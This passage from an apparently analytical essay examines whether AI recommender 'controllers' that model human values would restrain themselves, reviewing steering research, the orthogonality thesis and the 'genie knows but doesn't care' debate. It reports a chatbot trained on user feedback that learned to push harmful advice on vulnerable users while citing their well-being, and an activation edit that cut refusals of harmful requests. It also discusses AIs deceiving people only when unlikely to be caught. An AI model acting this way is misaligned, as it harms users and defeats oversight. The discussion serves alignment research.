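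A real controller would only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the controller and Mara's sister to make the same predictions about Mara, but the controller would probably predict her better. They must also divide up the data in the same way, and critics had objected that the choice of division can change the answer. Suppose Mara watches either a lot in both seasons or a little in both. We can tell which kind of viewer she is from either season alone. If we record the same facts as her yearly total and the difference between the seasons, we can't tell which kind she is from the difference, so the two numbers share no information. Wentworth answers that the physical world has a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them.

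That answer works better for gases than for people. Mara's clicks in spring and autumn both reflect her habits and weaknesses, among other things. What her clicks have in common with her letters to friends may be closer to her values. Both ways of dividing the evidence about her are reasonable, but they favour different concepts.

A newer theory by Sam Eisenstat, introduced in *Condensation*, allows for many concepts at different levels, with each latent explaining a particular subset of the observations. Applied to people, one latent might cover everybody, another a single culture and a third only Mara. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. In the exact version of his theorem, two models agree on each concept taken together with the broader ones above it, but only if each observation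 is enough on its own to work out every latent that contributes to it. A single evening of television doesn't reveal all of Mara's values, so only the approximate version could apply, with weaker guarantees. According to *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, research on natural latents still has too few precisely worked examples.

None of these theorems covers how hard it is to find a concept. Text encrypted with a good cipher keeps all the information in the original message, and so determines the message in the theorems' sense, but it is practically impossible to read without the key. Trained networks are probably much easier to read than encrypted text, and researchers have measured directions inside language models that track particular values.

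Even a readable concept would need interpretation. Suppose Mara's sister treats regret as a sign of what Mara really wants, and that each season shows enough regret to identify what that is. The service's latent would then determine the reward function that the sister attributes to Mara. It would also determine the reversed function, since changing the sign doesn't change the information. The builders would have to supply the sign themselves, perhaps from a few evenings that everyone agrees were bad for her.

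## What experiments on language models show about value concepts and user models

Researchers have found directions inside language models that track named human values, and have changed the models' choices by strengthening or weakening these directions. This is the best evidence for premise 3, that values form a compact concept which builders could locate. But all of these models learned about values from text rather than by controlling people.

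### How to find a value direction

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called *activations*. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each list has 3,584 numbers. A *value direction* is a direction in the space of these lists that tracks a value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, find one for a value such as benevolence by comparing averages:

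1. Collect the model's answers to 26,334 real chatbot questions that touch on values.
2. Have a second model sort the answers into those that express benevolence and those that don't.
3. Average the activations within each group.
4. Subtract the average for the answers without benevolence from the average for the answers with it.

As an invented example, if each list had only two entries and the averages were (3, 1) with benevolence and (1, 2) without, the value direction would be their difference, (2, −1). To read benevolence in a new text, researchers would multiply its activations by the matching entries of the direction and add the results. A text with activations (4, 1) would score 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1. To *steer* the model, they would add a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs. Adding the direction twice would move (1, 3) to (5,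 1), which scores 9.

Many studies instead train a *probe*, a small model that learns to detect a value from activations. A probe can be accurate even when the activations it relies on have little influence on what the model does. Han and colleagues trained probes that identified value-laden answers almost perfectly, but steering with the probes' weights had less effect than steering with the averages. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, steering Qwen2.5-7B with the averages raised its scores for the chosen values by 2.41 points, compared with 1.72 for the probes' weights. Only steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour, and it needs a control, because a large change to the activations in any direction can disrupt a network.

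### From abstract values to particular choices

A controller's value concepts have to work in situations that never name the value, because its options don't come labelled as kind or unfair. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this for ten values, including equality, integrity, curiosity and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe for each value on short explanations of abstract sentences, half about the value and half unrelated. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each word from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value, and the probes learned to predict these scores.

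The researchers then applied the probes to stories and to reasoning about decisions. The curiosity probe, for example, should respond to a story in which children find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, even though the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the probes responded more to texts about their own value than to texts about the other nine, so the probes were probably not just detecting moral or emotional language in general.

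Strengthening the direction given by a probe's weights also made a model more likely to choose whichever of two actions fitted the value, and weakening it made that choice less likely. Steering the models this way did not change their judgements about whether abstract passages concerned a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may serve as stable anchors, but the models were also nearly certain about most of those passages, which left little room for change.

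For the stories and decisions, the researchers had removed the items on which a model leaned strongly one way. The result therefore shows that value directions can change a model's choice when it has no strong preference. In a controller's hardest cases, the controller does have one. The video service, for example, has a clear reason to prefer the series to the film. Stronger steering might overcome such a preference, but Zhang and colleagues observed that steering stops working when it is too strong.

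*BACH-V* also relies on a language model's judgment of which words relate to a value, and different models' judgments about values can conflict. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. On 48% of the texts, some models' ratings were supportive and others' were opposed. Asking the models to rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%. In *BACH-V*, ratings of the stories by three more advanced models agreed closely with the probes, which is reassuring, but a human panel would have been a more independent check.

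In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) derived directions from contrasting actions, which brought their study closer to conduct. They wrote 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese about twelve Chinese social values, such as justice and integrity, and translated them into five other languages. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds the value and another that sacrifices it for a short-term or personal gain. Across four models and four of the languages, steering with these directions raised agreement with the value-aligned action by an average of 5.87 points, from starting scores between about 64 and 94.

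The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gained only 1.26 points. Its high starting scores left limited room to improve, but a model with 8 billion parameters started about as high and gained between 3 and 7 points in each language. This is a reason not to assume that results from small models carry over to the far more capable systems now in use, though a single comparison can't show that larger models are harder to steer.

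### Whether the directions match the structure of human values

A direction that produces kind answers could work only on the test questions. A more demanding test is whether the directions for different values relate to each other as the values do in people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to go together and opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict.

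In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used a version of the circle with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. If a model's value directions follow the circle, the similarity between two of them should be close to the cosine of the angle between the values, which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers extracted each direction from pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the value and one neutral, and compared the predicted and actual similarities for all 190 pairs of values.

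The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A rank correlation of 1 means the similarities came in exactly the predicted order, and 0 means no relation.

| Source of the directions | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences between sparse features of the activations | 0.51 | 0.33 |
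| Average differences between activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations, as a baseline | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Three methods that search for whatever produces the desired answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Average differences recovered part of the human structure, even when the researchers used fresh examples, reworded every question and answer, or favoured examples that expressed only one value. The methods differed in a similar way under another theory, which groups moral concerns into families.

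The searched-for directions in the last row steered the intended value about as well as the others, even though their arrangement bore almost no relation to the circle. Steering towards one value with an average difference also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, but the searched-for directions did not affect other values in this pattern. As with training a reporter, builders who searched for a direction that made a controller behave well in tests might find one that had unpredictable effects elsewhere.

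Even the best match, a correlation of 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. Larger models within a family matched the circle better, but generally capable models did not always match it well. Gemma-4-31B, a strong open model from Google, scored 0.38, slightly below a Qwen model with about an eighth as many parameters.

The circle could also come from which topics appear together in text, even if the model has learned little about any person's values. People who write about charity often write about fairness in the same passage and seldom about dominating others. Rewording the examples doesn't change their topics, so the test can't distinguish a concept of benevolence from a concept of the subjects that benevolent people discuss.

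### Strengthening benevolence in a game

The closest example of a value concept limiting conduct comes from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of text-based games in which an agent tries to earn points and complete achievements. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark scores an agent's power by combining the physical energy and money it controls with its influence on others' well-being and on social status. It counts actions that break a fixed set of moral rules as violations.

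Han and colleagues ran the games with Qwen2.5-7B while strengthening its benevolence or power direction. They derived *intrinsic* directions from answers the model gave without instructions about values, and *prompted* directions from answers it gave when told to prioritise the value. The table shows the change relative to the unsteered model.

| Direction strengthened | Power-seeking | Violations |
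|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic benevolence | −3.2% | −9.8% |
| Prompted benevolence | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Intrinsic power | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Prompted power | +11.3% | +12.3% |

A direction found in ordinary chatbot answers thus also affected decisions in a game, making the agent less likely to choose harmful options while it pursued another objective. This is close to self-limitation, but the researchers supplied the restraint by adding the direction throughout the game. The unsteered model contained the same direction but committed more violations.

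The result needs a stronger test, because Han and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, no comparison with a random direction and no game scores. An agent that plays badly may gain less power and break fewer rules simply because it gets less done. The rise in scores under power steering is some evidence against this explanation, since disruption alone would probably have lowered those scores too. The reductions may also understate what benevolence steering can do, because in the researchers' questionnaire tests, steering had less effect on values a model already expressed strongly.

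*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) found a weaker link between the values models state and how they behave in games. Models trained to give less weight to power in value surveys did not reliably seek less power in MACHIAVELLI. Their power scores changed by 0.00, +5.45 and −1.69 in three comparisons.

Han and colleagues also subtracted each intrinsic direction from its prompted counterpart, and the remainders for all ten values pointed in similar directions. Strengthening the average of these remainders made models more obedient, even to instructions to answer harmful requests. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 89% of such requests, up from 27%. Builders who took a benevolence direction from instructed answers could therefore make a controller more obedient to its operator as well as more benevolent. If the operator wanted to keep Mara watching even if it harmed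 her, the added obedience would work against the added benevolence.

### What models believe about their users

A benevolence direction says nothing about Mara in particular. To avoid leaving her worse off, a controller also needs information about her, and language models do form beliefs about the people they talk to. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a way to read and change those beliefs in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It works as follows:

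1. Give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether her intent is benign or adversarial. Record the probability it assigns to each answer.
2. Compress the model's activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. Ask a second copy of the model the same questions without showing it the conversation, and add the 128 numbers, in expanded form, to its activations.
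4. Adjust the compression and expansion until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

The second copy has no access to the conversation, so the 128 numbers must contain whatever the first copy believes about the user. The method aims to recover the model's belief, true or false, so it needs no facts about real users. The researchers used about 58,000 conversations and prompts and covered 13 attributes, including education, income, emotional state and trust in AI.

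Changing the 128 numbers changed the models' answers. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, steering these numbers towards a different answer succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the full activations. Steering in random directions by the same amount changed 13% of answers. But steering one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the other attributes, so the model's representations of them were not neatly separated.

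The beliefs also affected how the model treated people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but 62% of them after Holmov and colleagues shifted its belief about the user's intent from adversarial towards benign. Random directions and changes to its belief about the user's gender had much weaker effects. A user model can therefore change a system's decisions even when the request stays the same, and a compact edit is enough to alter the user model.

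The edit may have changed more than a belief about intent. In all three models, the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational manner were almost identical. A single general estimate of how safe an interaction is may shape the models' answers about all four attributes. More than half of the training texts were adversarial prompts, so these directions could also reflect how dangerous the request itself seems.

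In the study, probes trained on messages in which users stated their attributes, or gave stereotypical cues to them, scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on beliefs the models had formed in natural conversations. This matters for how builders test a value concept, because a probe that works when Mara announces that she values sleep may fail when she only complains about being tired.

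The three models also represented users in partly similar ways. The researchers rotated one model's user representations to line up with another's, then transferred the 128 numbers representing a user. This changed the second model's belief to match the first's in 53 to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. The result modestly supports the idea that different learners form similar concepts, although language models learn from similar text, which could also explain the similarity.

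None of the 13 attributes describes what a user values or what would be good for her. The study shows that models keep compact, usable information about people, but not that this information includes people's values. A salesperson could likewise record a customer's income, mood and trust in the shop without recording whether she needs the product.

### A system that learned whom to manipulate

Only one of these experiments, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained a model to influence the people it dealt with. It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chatbot that almost always behaved well. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. Training then reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations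 and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Some users, called *gameable*, rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot was given notes on each user that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

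The chatbot was a controller, since it earned reward by getting people to approve of it. It learned to distinguish users by how they would respond, but it didn't need a concept of vulnerability to do so, because any cue that predicted reward was enough. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible.

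In another version, gameable and other users started with identical messages and notes, so the chatbot could only find out who was gameable by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with other users, who were therefore also at risk from its mistakes.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, it suggests that monitoring a controller with a value direction could fail. If the direction tracks talk about caring for people, it might indicate strong benevolence while the model encourages a gambler to place another bet.

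Targeting vulnerable people also doesn't require knowing what is good for them. To exploit the gambler, the chatbot has to predict that he will reward encouragement, which it can do without representing how gambling harms him. A language model has probably already learned about those harms from its training text, but the reward did not encourage it to use that knowledge in its decisions.

These results date from 2024 and come only from simulated users. The researchers found that Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this kind of training. Nobody appears to have since repeated the targeting result with real users' feedback. The nearest attempt is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which trained a chatbot partly on the "love" reactions that users gave its messages. When training weighted these reactions heavily, the chatbot overused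 affectionate goodbyes, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. It had learned to exploit the feedback, but only with a stock phrase that happened to attract reactions.

Other research shows that language models given a hidden aim can steer real people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers such an aim. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The paper also cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Neither study tests whether training on real people's reactions teaches a model to single out vulnerable people.

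### An experiment that would test the question directly

The studies of value directions didn't train controllers. Williams and colleagues did, but they examined only the controllers' outputs and written reasoning, not their activations. A direct test would train controllers and look for value directions in their activations. It could start with networks that have never seen human text, so that any value concept they formed would have to come from dealing with people.

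The people would be simulated, because the experimenters need to know their true values. Each would have a reward function and a biased planner, as in the video recommender of Gorman and Armstrong. The experimenters would also make sure that the chance of accepting an option and its worth to the person varied independently. In Mara's case, the options might look like this, with invented numbers:

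| Option | Chance that Mara keeps watching | Worth to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping documentary | 0.8 | +3 |
| Cliffhanger series | 0.8 | −2 |
| Slow film | 0.5 | +3 |
| Dull repeat | 0.5 | −2 |

A direction that tracks worth should score the documentary and the film highly, while one that tracks engagement should score the documentary and the series highly. Comparing only the documentary and the repeat would not distinguish the two directions.

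The experimenters would then proceed as follows:

1. **Train three kinds of network on the same amount of experience.** A narrow controller earns reward only for viewing. A broad controller receives a different task each day, such as selling a bicycle, calming someone down or changing a vote. A predictor forecasts what people will do but never influences them.
2. **Look for worth inside each network.** Train probes on some people and test them on others, and check whether they predict worth better than engagement and approval do. Also train a probe on the raw records of behaviour, in case the probe is working out people's values by itself.
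3. **Strengthen the worth direction while the controllers choose.** Compare the results with random directions of the same size and with an engagement direction. Report how well each controller still does its job, so that restraint can't be confused with incompetence.
4. **Remove the cost of doing harm.** Lock people into their subscriptions and see whether the controllers still avoid the series. Run this test with and without steering, since restraint without steering would be the more striking result.

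If the hopeful argument is right, the broad controller will represent worth more clearly than the narrow one, and strengthening that representation will make it switch from the series to the documentary. Comparing the controllers with the predictor would show whether a network learns anything from influencing people that it wouldn't learn from watching them. If all three networks represented engagement well and worth poorly, premise 3 would fail for systems that learn only from behaviour.

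The outcome would depend on how strongly the simulated people's values affected what they did, just as the service needed to represent Mara's regret only if the regret changed her viewing. The experimenters should vary the strength of this link and report how strong it must be before a worth direction appears. Data on how often real viewers act on their regrets could then indicate which simulated result is most relevant to them.

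A companion experiment could repeat Williams and colleagues' training on a language model and measure its value directions after every round. The model would start with concepts of well-being learned from text, and the training would reward it for acting against some people's well-being. If the direction for a user's well-being still distinguished good advice from bad after the model had learned to give bad advice, builders could try to reconnect that direction to the model's decisions. If the direction came to represent encouragement to gamble as good for the gambler, control training would have damaged the concept they hoped to use.

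## Why understanding values does not by itself produce restraint

Suppose the first three premises hold, so that a controller contains a compact and accurate concept of what Mara values. Premise 4 is that this concept can govern the controller's choices. The main objection is that a system can represent what someone values without being guided by it, so the controller could model Mara's values perfectly and still show her the series.

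### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Researchers often sum up this objection as "the genie knows, but doesn't care", a phrase from a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Bensinger was answering people who thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see what its builders had meant. His argument runs roughly as follows:

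1. A highly intelligent AI would form an accurate picture of human values, perhaps better than our own.
2. What the AI does with that picture depends on its objective, which its builders set while it was still simple.
3. The builders had no complete picture of human values at that time, so the objective captures those values imperfectly.
4. When the AI later understands what the builders meant, it judges the option of adopting their values by the objective it already has, which gives it no reason to switch.

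To instruct a young AI to adopt our real values once it can work them out, its builders would have to use terms it could already follow. They would also have to give it a test of what counts as our real values, and the AI would keep applying any mistakes in that test after it became more capable. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes Bensinger's remark that the programmers' "imperfect understanding remains the causal basis" of what the AI does, however much it learns later.

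*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates step 4 with an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. Someone suggests remaking itself to pursue happiness instead. The AI correctly predicts that it would be happy afterwards and would never want to change back, but it declines because it also predicts that there would be fewer cubes. Most of us would likewise refuse a pill that made us care only about titanium cubes, even though we would be glad afterwards that we had taken it.

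Step 2 fits hand-written objectives better than trained ones. Nobody writes out a language model's objective in advance. Training shapes the model's aims gradually while it is also learning about people, so it may understand people accurately before its aims have settled.

### A value estimate used only for prediction

Mara's case shows how a concept of someone's values can improve a service's predictions without restraining it. Suppose the service first predicts her viewing from past clicks alone, then acquires a perfect concept of her values. It now predicts that regret will sometimes make her switch off the series and that she will stay with the film slightly more often than her clicks suggested. The revised chances are invented.

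| Option | Chance of watching, from clicks alone | Chance of watching, using her values too | Worth to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.50 | 0.55 | +3 |
| Cliffhanger series | 0.80 | 0.72 | −2 |

The service now predicts better, but it still picks the series. If regret had lowered the figure for the series below 0.55, the service would have switched to the film, but only to keep her watching. The concept wouldn't restrain the service even if restraint didn't reduce her viewing. The service would have no preference between the series and a documentary that held her attention equally well and was worth +3 to her.

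The service gives the last column no weight. If it scored each option by the chance of watching plus w times the option's worth to Mara, it would choose the film whenever w was above 0.034. Learning more about Mara makes the last column more accurate but leaves w at zero. Builders could try to make the system's choices depend on its learned concept of human values, or design a system from the start to satisfy people's preferences, but neither happens just because the concept is accurate.

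### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The general principle behind the genie argument is the *orthogonality thesis*. As Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be a superb planner, and an agent's power comes from its planning skill.

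People often read more into the thesis than it contains:

- It concerns which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that all combinations are equally likely, or that it would be easy to give an AI whatever goal we like.
- It doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone can never motivate anyone. It would be enough if an agent's standing desires could be strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
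- It is compatible with moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them. An AI might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.
- It allows exceptions. Very complex goals need a certain amount of memory, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis therefore means that we can't infer restraint from intelligence alone. It gives no way to estimate how often a particular kind of training would produce a system that limits itself, which is the more useful question for premise 4.

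### Whether a clever system could misread its instructions so badly

Some critics think the genie is impossible. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) describes an AI that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Its engineers protest that this isn't what they meant. The AI knows that some of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short, so it should suspect that its reasoning has gone wrong. To carry on with the plan, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't.

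Loosemore thinks no system this confused could become an unstoppable superintelligence. If someone did build one, he expects it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to consider far more context. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says more cautiously that the result would "(probably)" be safer.

This is a good argument about a system that is trying to do what its builders meant. For such a system, a protest from the builders is evidence that it has misunderstood its task, and ignoring evidence is a failure of intelligence. But a service that earns reward for viewing makes no such error when it shows Mara the series. It could learn from its engineers that they had wanted viewers to enjoy themselves and still have no reason to correct its estimate of 0.72.

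Loosemore also defends using code to check plans against the programmers' intentions. He quotes Yudkowsky's worry that an AI told to keep its programmers satisfied might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore replies that an AI required to ask first would break its own rule by rewiring them before it asked. That seems right if asking first is actually one of the AI's goals. But giving the AI that goal is the difficulty in premise 4, which the reply assumes has been solved.

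His preferred design is a network that chooses actions by satisfying many weak constraints at once, as he believes human minds do. Today's language models are much closer to this than to the rigid logical systems he criticises, and they follow instructions sensibly most of the time. But the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings was also a network of this kind, and it learned to encourage gamblers who rated encouragement highly.

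### Whether learning a goal already involves ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to get from intelligence to ethics by a different route. Even a dull goal such as maximising paperclips is underspecified. Do staples count? Does a clip that is 20 nanometres long and could never hold paper? Nobody can write down all the answers in advance, so the AI has to work out part of its own goal. Petersen argues that this would lead it towards ethics:

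1. The AI can't test a final goal against some deeper goal, because the deeper goal would then be the real one. It can look for coherence among its possible goals, its beliefs and its plans, much as a person does when working out what she really wants.
2. Coherence has to hold over time. A woman who didn't mind pain on future Tuesdays might book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She would then have to hire thugs to drag her there, since on the day itself she would mind very much.
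3. Software can copy itself, merge and swap memories, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate successor. Coherence therefore extends to successors.
4. The same thread runs backwards to the AI's predecessors, who include its human designers, and through them to everyone else.
5. Forming one's goals by seeking coherence among the goals of all these people is, or is very close to, ethical reasoning.

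Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical for the reasons he gives at about 30%, because each claim in his argument is plausible but all of them have to be true. He excludes AIs whose goals are simple enough to need no learning. A recommender that maximises minutes watched seems to be one of these, because a minute of viewing needs far less interpretation than happiness does. The argument is more likely to apply to an assistant trained to be helpful.

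Step 4 is the weakest. An agent has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they will carry out its plans or abandon them. This is why Bostrom expects most agents to protect their final goals from change. An agent has no such reason to care what its predecessors wanted. According to a MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't then find contraception abhorrent. A service could likewise know exactly why its engineers rewarded viewing without caring about their reasons. Petersen recognises that coherence alone doesn't ensure restraint either, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could devote himself to maximising suffering.

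### What language models changed

Barnett's post set off a long argument by separating three achievements that earlier debates had often run together:

- **Understanding:** the AI represents human values somewhere inside it, perhaps where nobody can get at them.
- **Specification:** people have a function they can consult that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones.
- **Caring:** the AI's choices depend on that function.

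Barnett agrees that MIRI's researchers never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and that they always expected it to be hard to make one care about those values. But he argues that they also expected the values to be hard to specify. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because the order left out everything else Mickey cared about.

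By 2023, GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers when asked which outcomes were bad. Barnett concluded that a specification of human values about as good as an ordinary person's judgement was achievable, and that MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

In the discussion under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to struggle to predict human judgements. He worried about the complexity of our values because it makes them hard to get into an AI's *preferences*, which he considers a much harder problem than getting them into its predictions. Another participant suggested that the target was now simple to describe, since a few lines of code could tell a system to ask GPT what is good. A sceptic answered that telling it to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever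 picks up is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. Defenders pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning.

Barnett's point about specification seems right for ordinary cases. A service can now query a language model about whether a late-night cliffhanger would be good for Mara and get a sensible answer. This helps builders with premise 3 and gives them something to connect to the system's decisions, but the service's own w is still zero until they do.

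Better understanding also makes the wrong goals easier to learn. As another commenter observed, the more a model knows about the world, the less extra information it takes to specify anything in it, so the intended goal's simplicity matters only relative to its rivals. Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training settles on it. If Mara's values take 60 bits and her momentary approval takes 50, training is 1,024 times more likely to settle on approval. If the model learns more about people and both figures fall by 40 bits, the ratio stays the same. The odds improve only if the figure for values falls by more than the figure for approval. At 12 bits for values and 10 for approval, approval would be only four times more likely.

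### How exactly an AI would have to care

Carlsmith thinks training is more likely to produce human-like motives than the comparison with evolution suggests. Natural selection could never have made our ancestors care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model has concepts of honesty and harm long before its training ends, so the rest of training can draw on them. He adds that good behaviour instilled in training has carried over fairly well to new situations. He thinks pessimists who treat an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence should treat its good behaviour as evidence too.

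Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might pick up some human-like preferences, but they expect little good to come of it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from their book's website, they argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. It might have different aims that happen to produce nice behaviour while its options are limited. A small amount of genuine concern would not be enough either. An AI that cared slightly about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for disaster, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever. Its other preferences would also interfere. Just as people who love nature would still like to get rid of some parasites, an AI that liked people might want to change us.

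These examples all involve an AI powerful enough to remake the world. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to hold back AIs smarter than people. He places his hope in less powerful systems that only have to refuse certain actions.

For controllers, however, the training goal matters more than this dispute. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that developers are training to be honest and harmless. A controller trained only to keep people watching also has the concept of harm if it began as a language model, but its reward does not train it to count harm against an option. Learning such concepts early therefore improves the odds of restraint mainly when developers are also training for it.

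Commenters on Barnett's post also disagreed about what it would mean for a model to care. One asked what evidence could show that a language model only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. For premise 4, it would be enough to test whether the model is less likely to choose an option it expects to cause harm, even when causing that harm would have no downside for the model. Another, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about our preferences and their guardrails, but not robustly. Robust caring would have to generalise correctly, leave no room for competing aims and survive much harder optimisation.

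### A limited comparison with psychopathy

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, whom Loosemore quotes, predicted in 2008 that AIs would pursue resources "like human sociopaths" unless they had explicit goals to the contrary. Research on psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour, makes this comparison more specific, though the findings conflict.

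James Blair's 1995 study of ten psychopathic and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals suggested that psychopaths have an impaired grasp of morality. Most people think that hitting someone would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. The psychopathic offenders didn't draw this distinction. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a 2010 paper by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, found instead that fourteen psychopathic offenders judged a set of moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy volunteers did.

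One explanation for Blair's result is that offenders condemned everything to make a good impression. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prisoners with a forced-choice version of the task that made this harder to do. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners distinguished the two kinds of wrong, although some components of the scores did.

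Two of these samples are very small, and agreeing with other people about invented dilemmas is only one part of moral understanding. At least some people can judge as others do without the usual concern if Cima and colleagues are right, but if Blair is right, a lack of concern also damages understanding, and the two aren't fully separable in humans. Neither result helps much in estimating the odds for an AI, which learns its moral concepts from text and has no childhood or emotions like ours to connect them to its choices.

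### Restraint that lasts only while people can resist

A controller with no concern for people may still treat them well for a long time, because it can use a good model of them to predict what would make them complain, leave or fight back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service can trick its subscribers into a longer contract. The trick earns 10 points if nobody notices and loses 40 if they do, while treating them honestly earns 2. If they notice with probability q, the trick earns 10(1 − q) − 40q, or 10 − 50q, on average. The service stays honest as long as q is above 0.16.

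The table compares this service with one that has the same incentives but also counts 9 points against any option that deceives people.

| Circumstances | Trick's score without the aversion | Trick's score with the aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers notice 30% of the time | −5, so honest | −14, so honest |
| Subscribers notice 10% of the time | 5, so deceives | −4, so honest |
| Subscribers can do nothing about it | 10, so deceives | 1, so honest |
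| They can do nothing, and the trick earns 100 | 100, so deceives | 91, so deceives |

In the first row, an observer could not tell the two services apart. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for AIs that might try to seize power, separating an AI's aversion to failing from its inhibition against the attempt itself. Only the inhibition remains once success is certain. The last row shows that a large enough prize can outweigh an inhibition of fixed strength. To hold whatever the stakes, the inhibition would have to work as a veto or grow with the harm.

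A more detailed model of people makes strategic restraint more selective. If the service can tell which subscribers check their bills, it can be honest with them and deceive the rest, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave good advice to everyone except the users who rewarded bad advice. The average number of complaints might then fall even as some people were harmed more.

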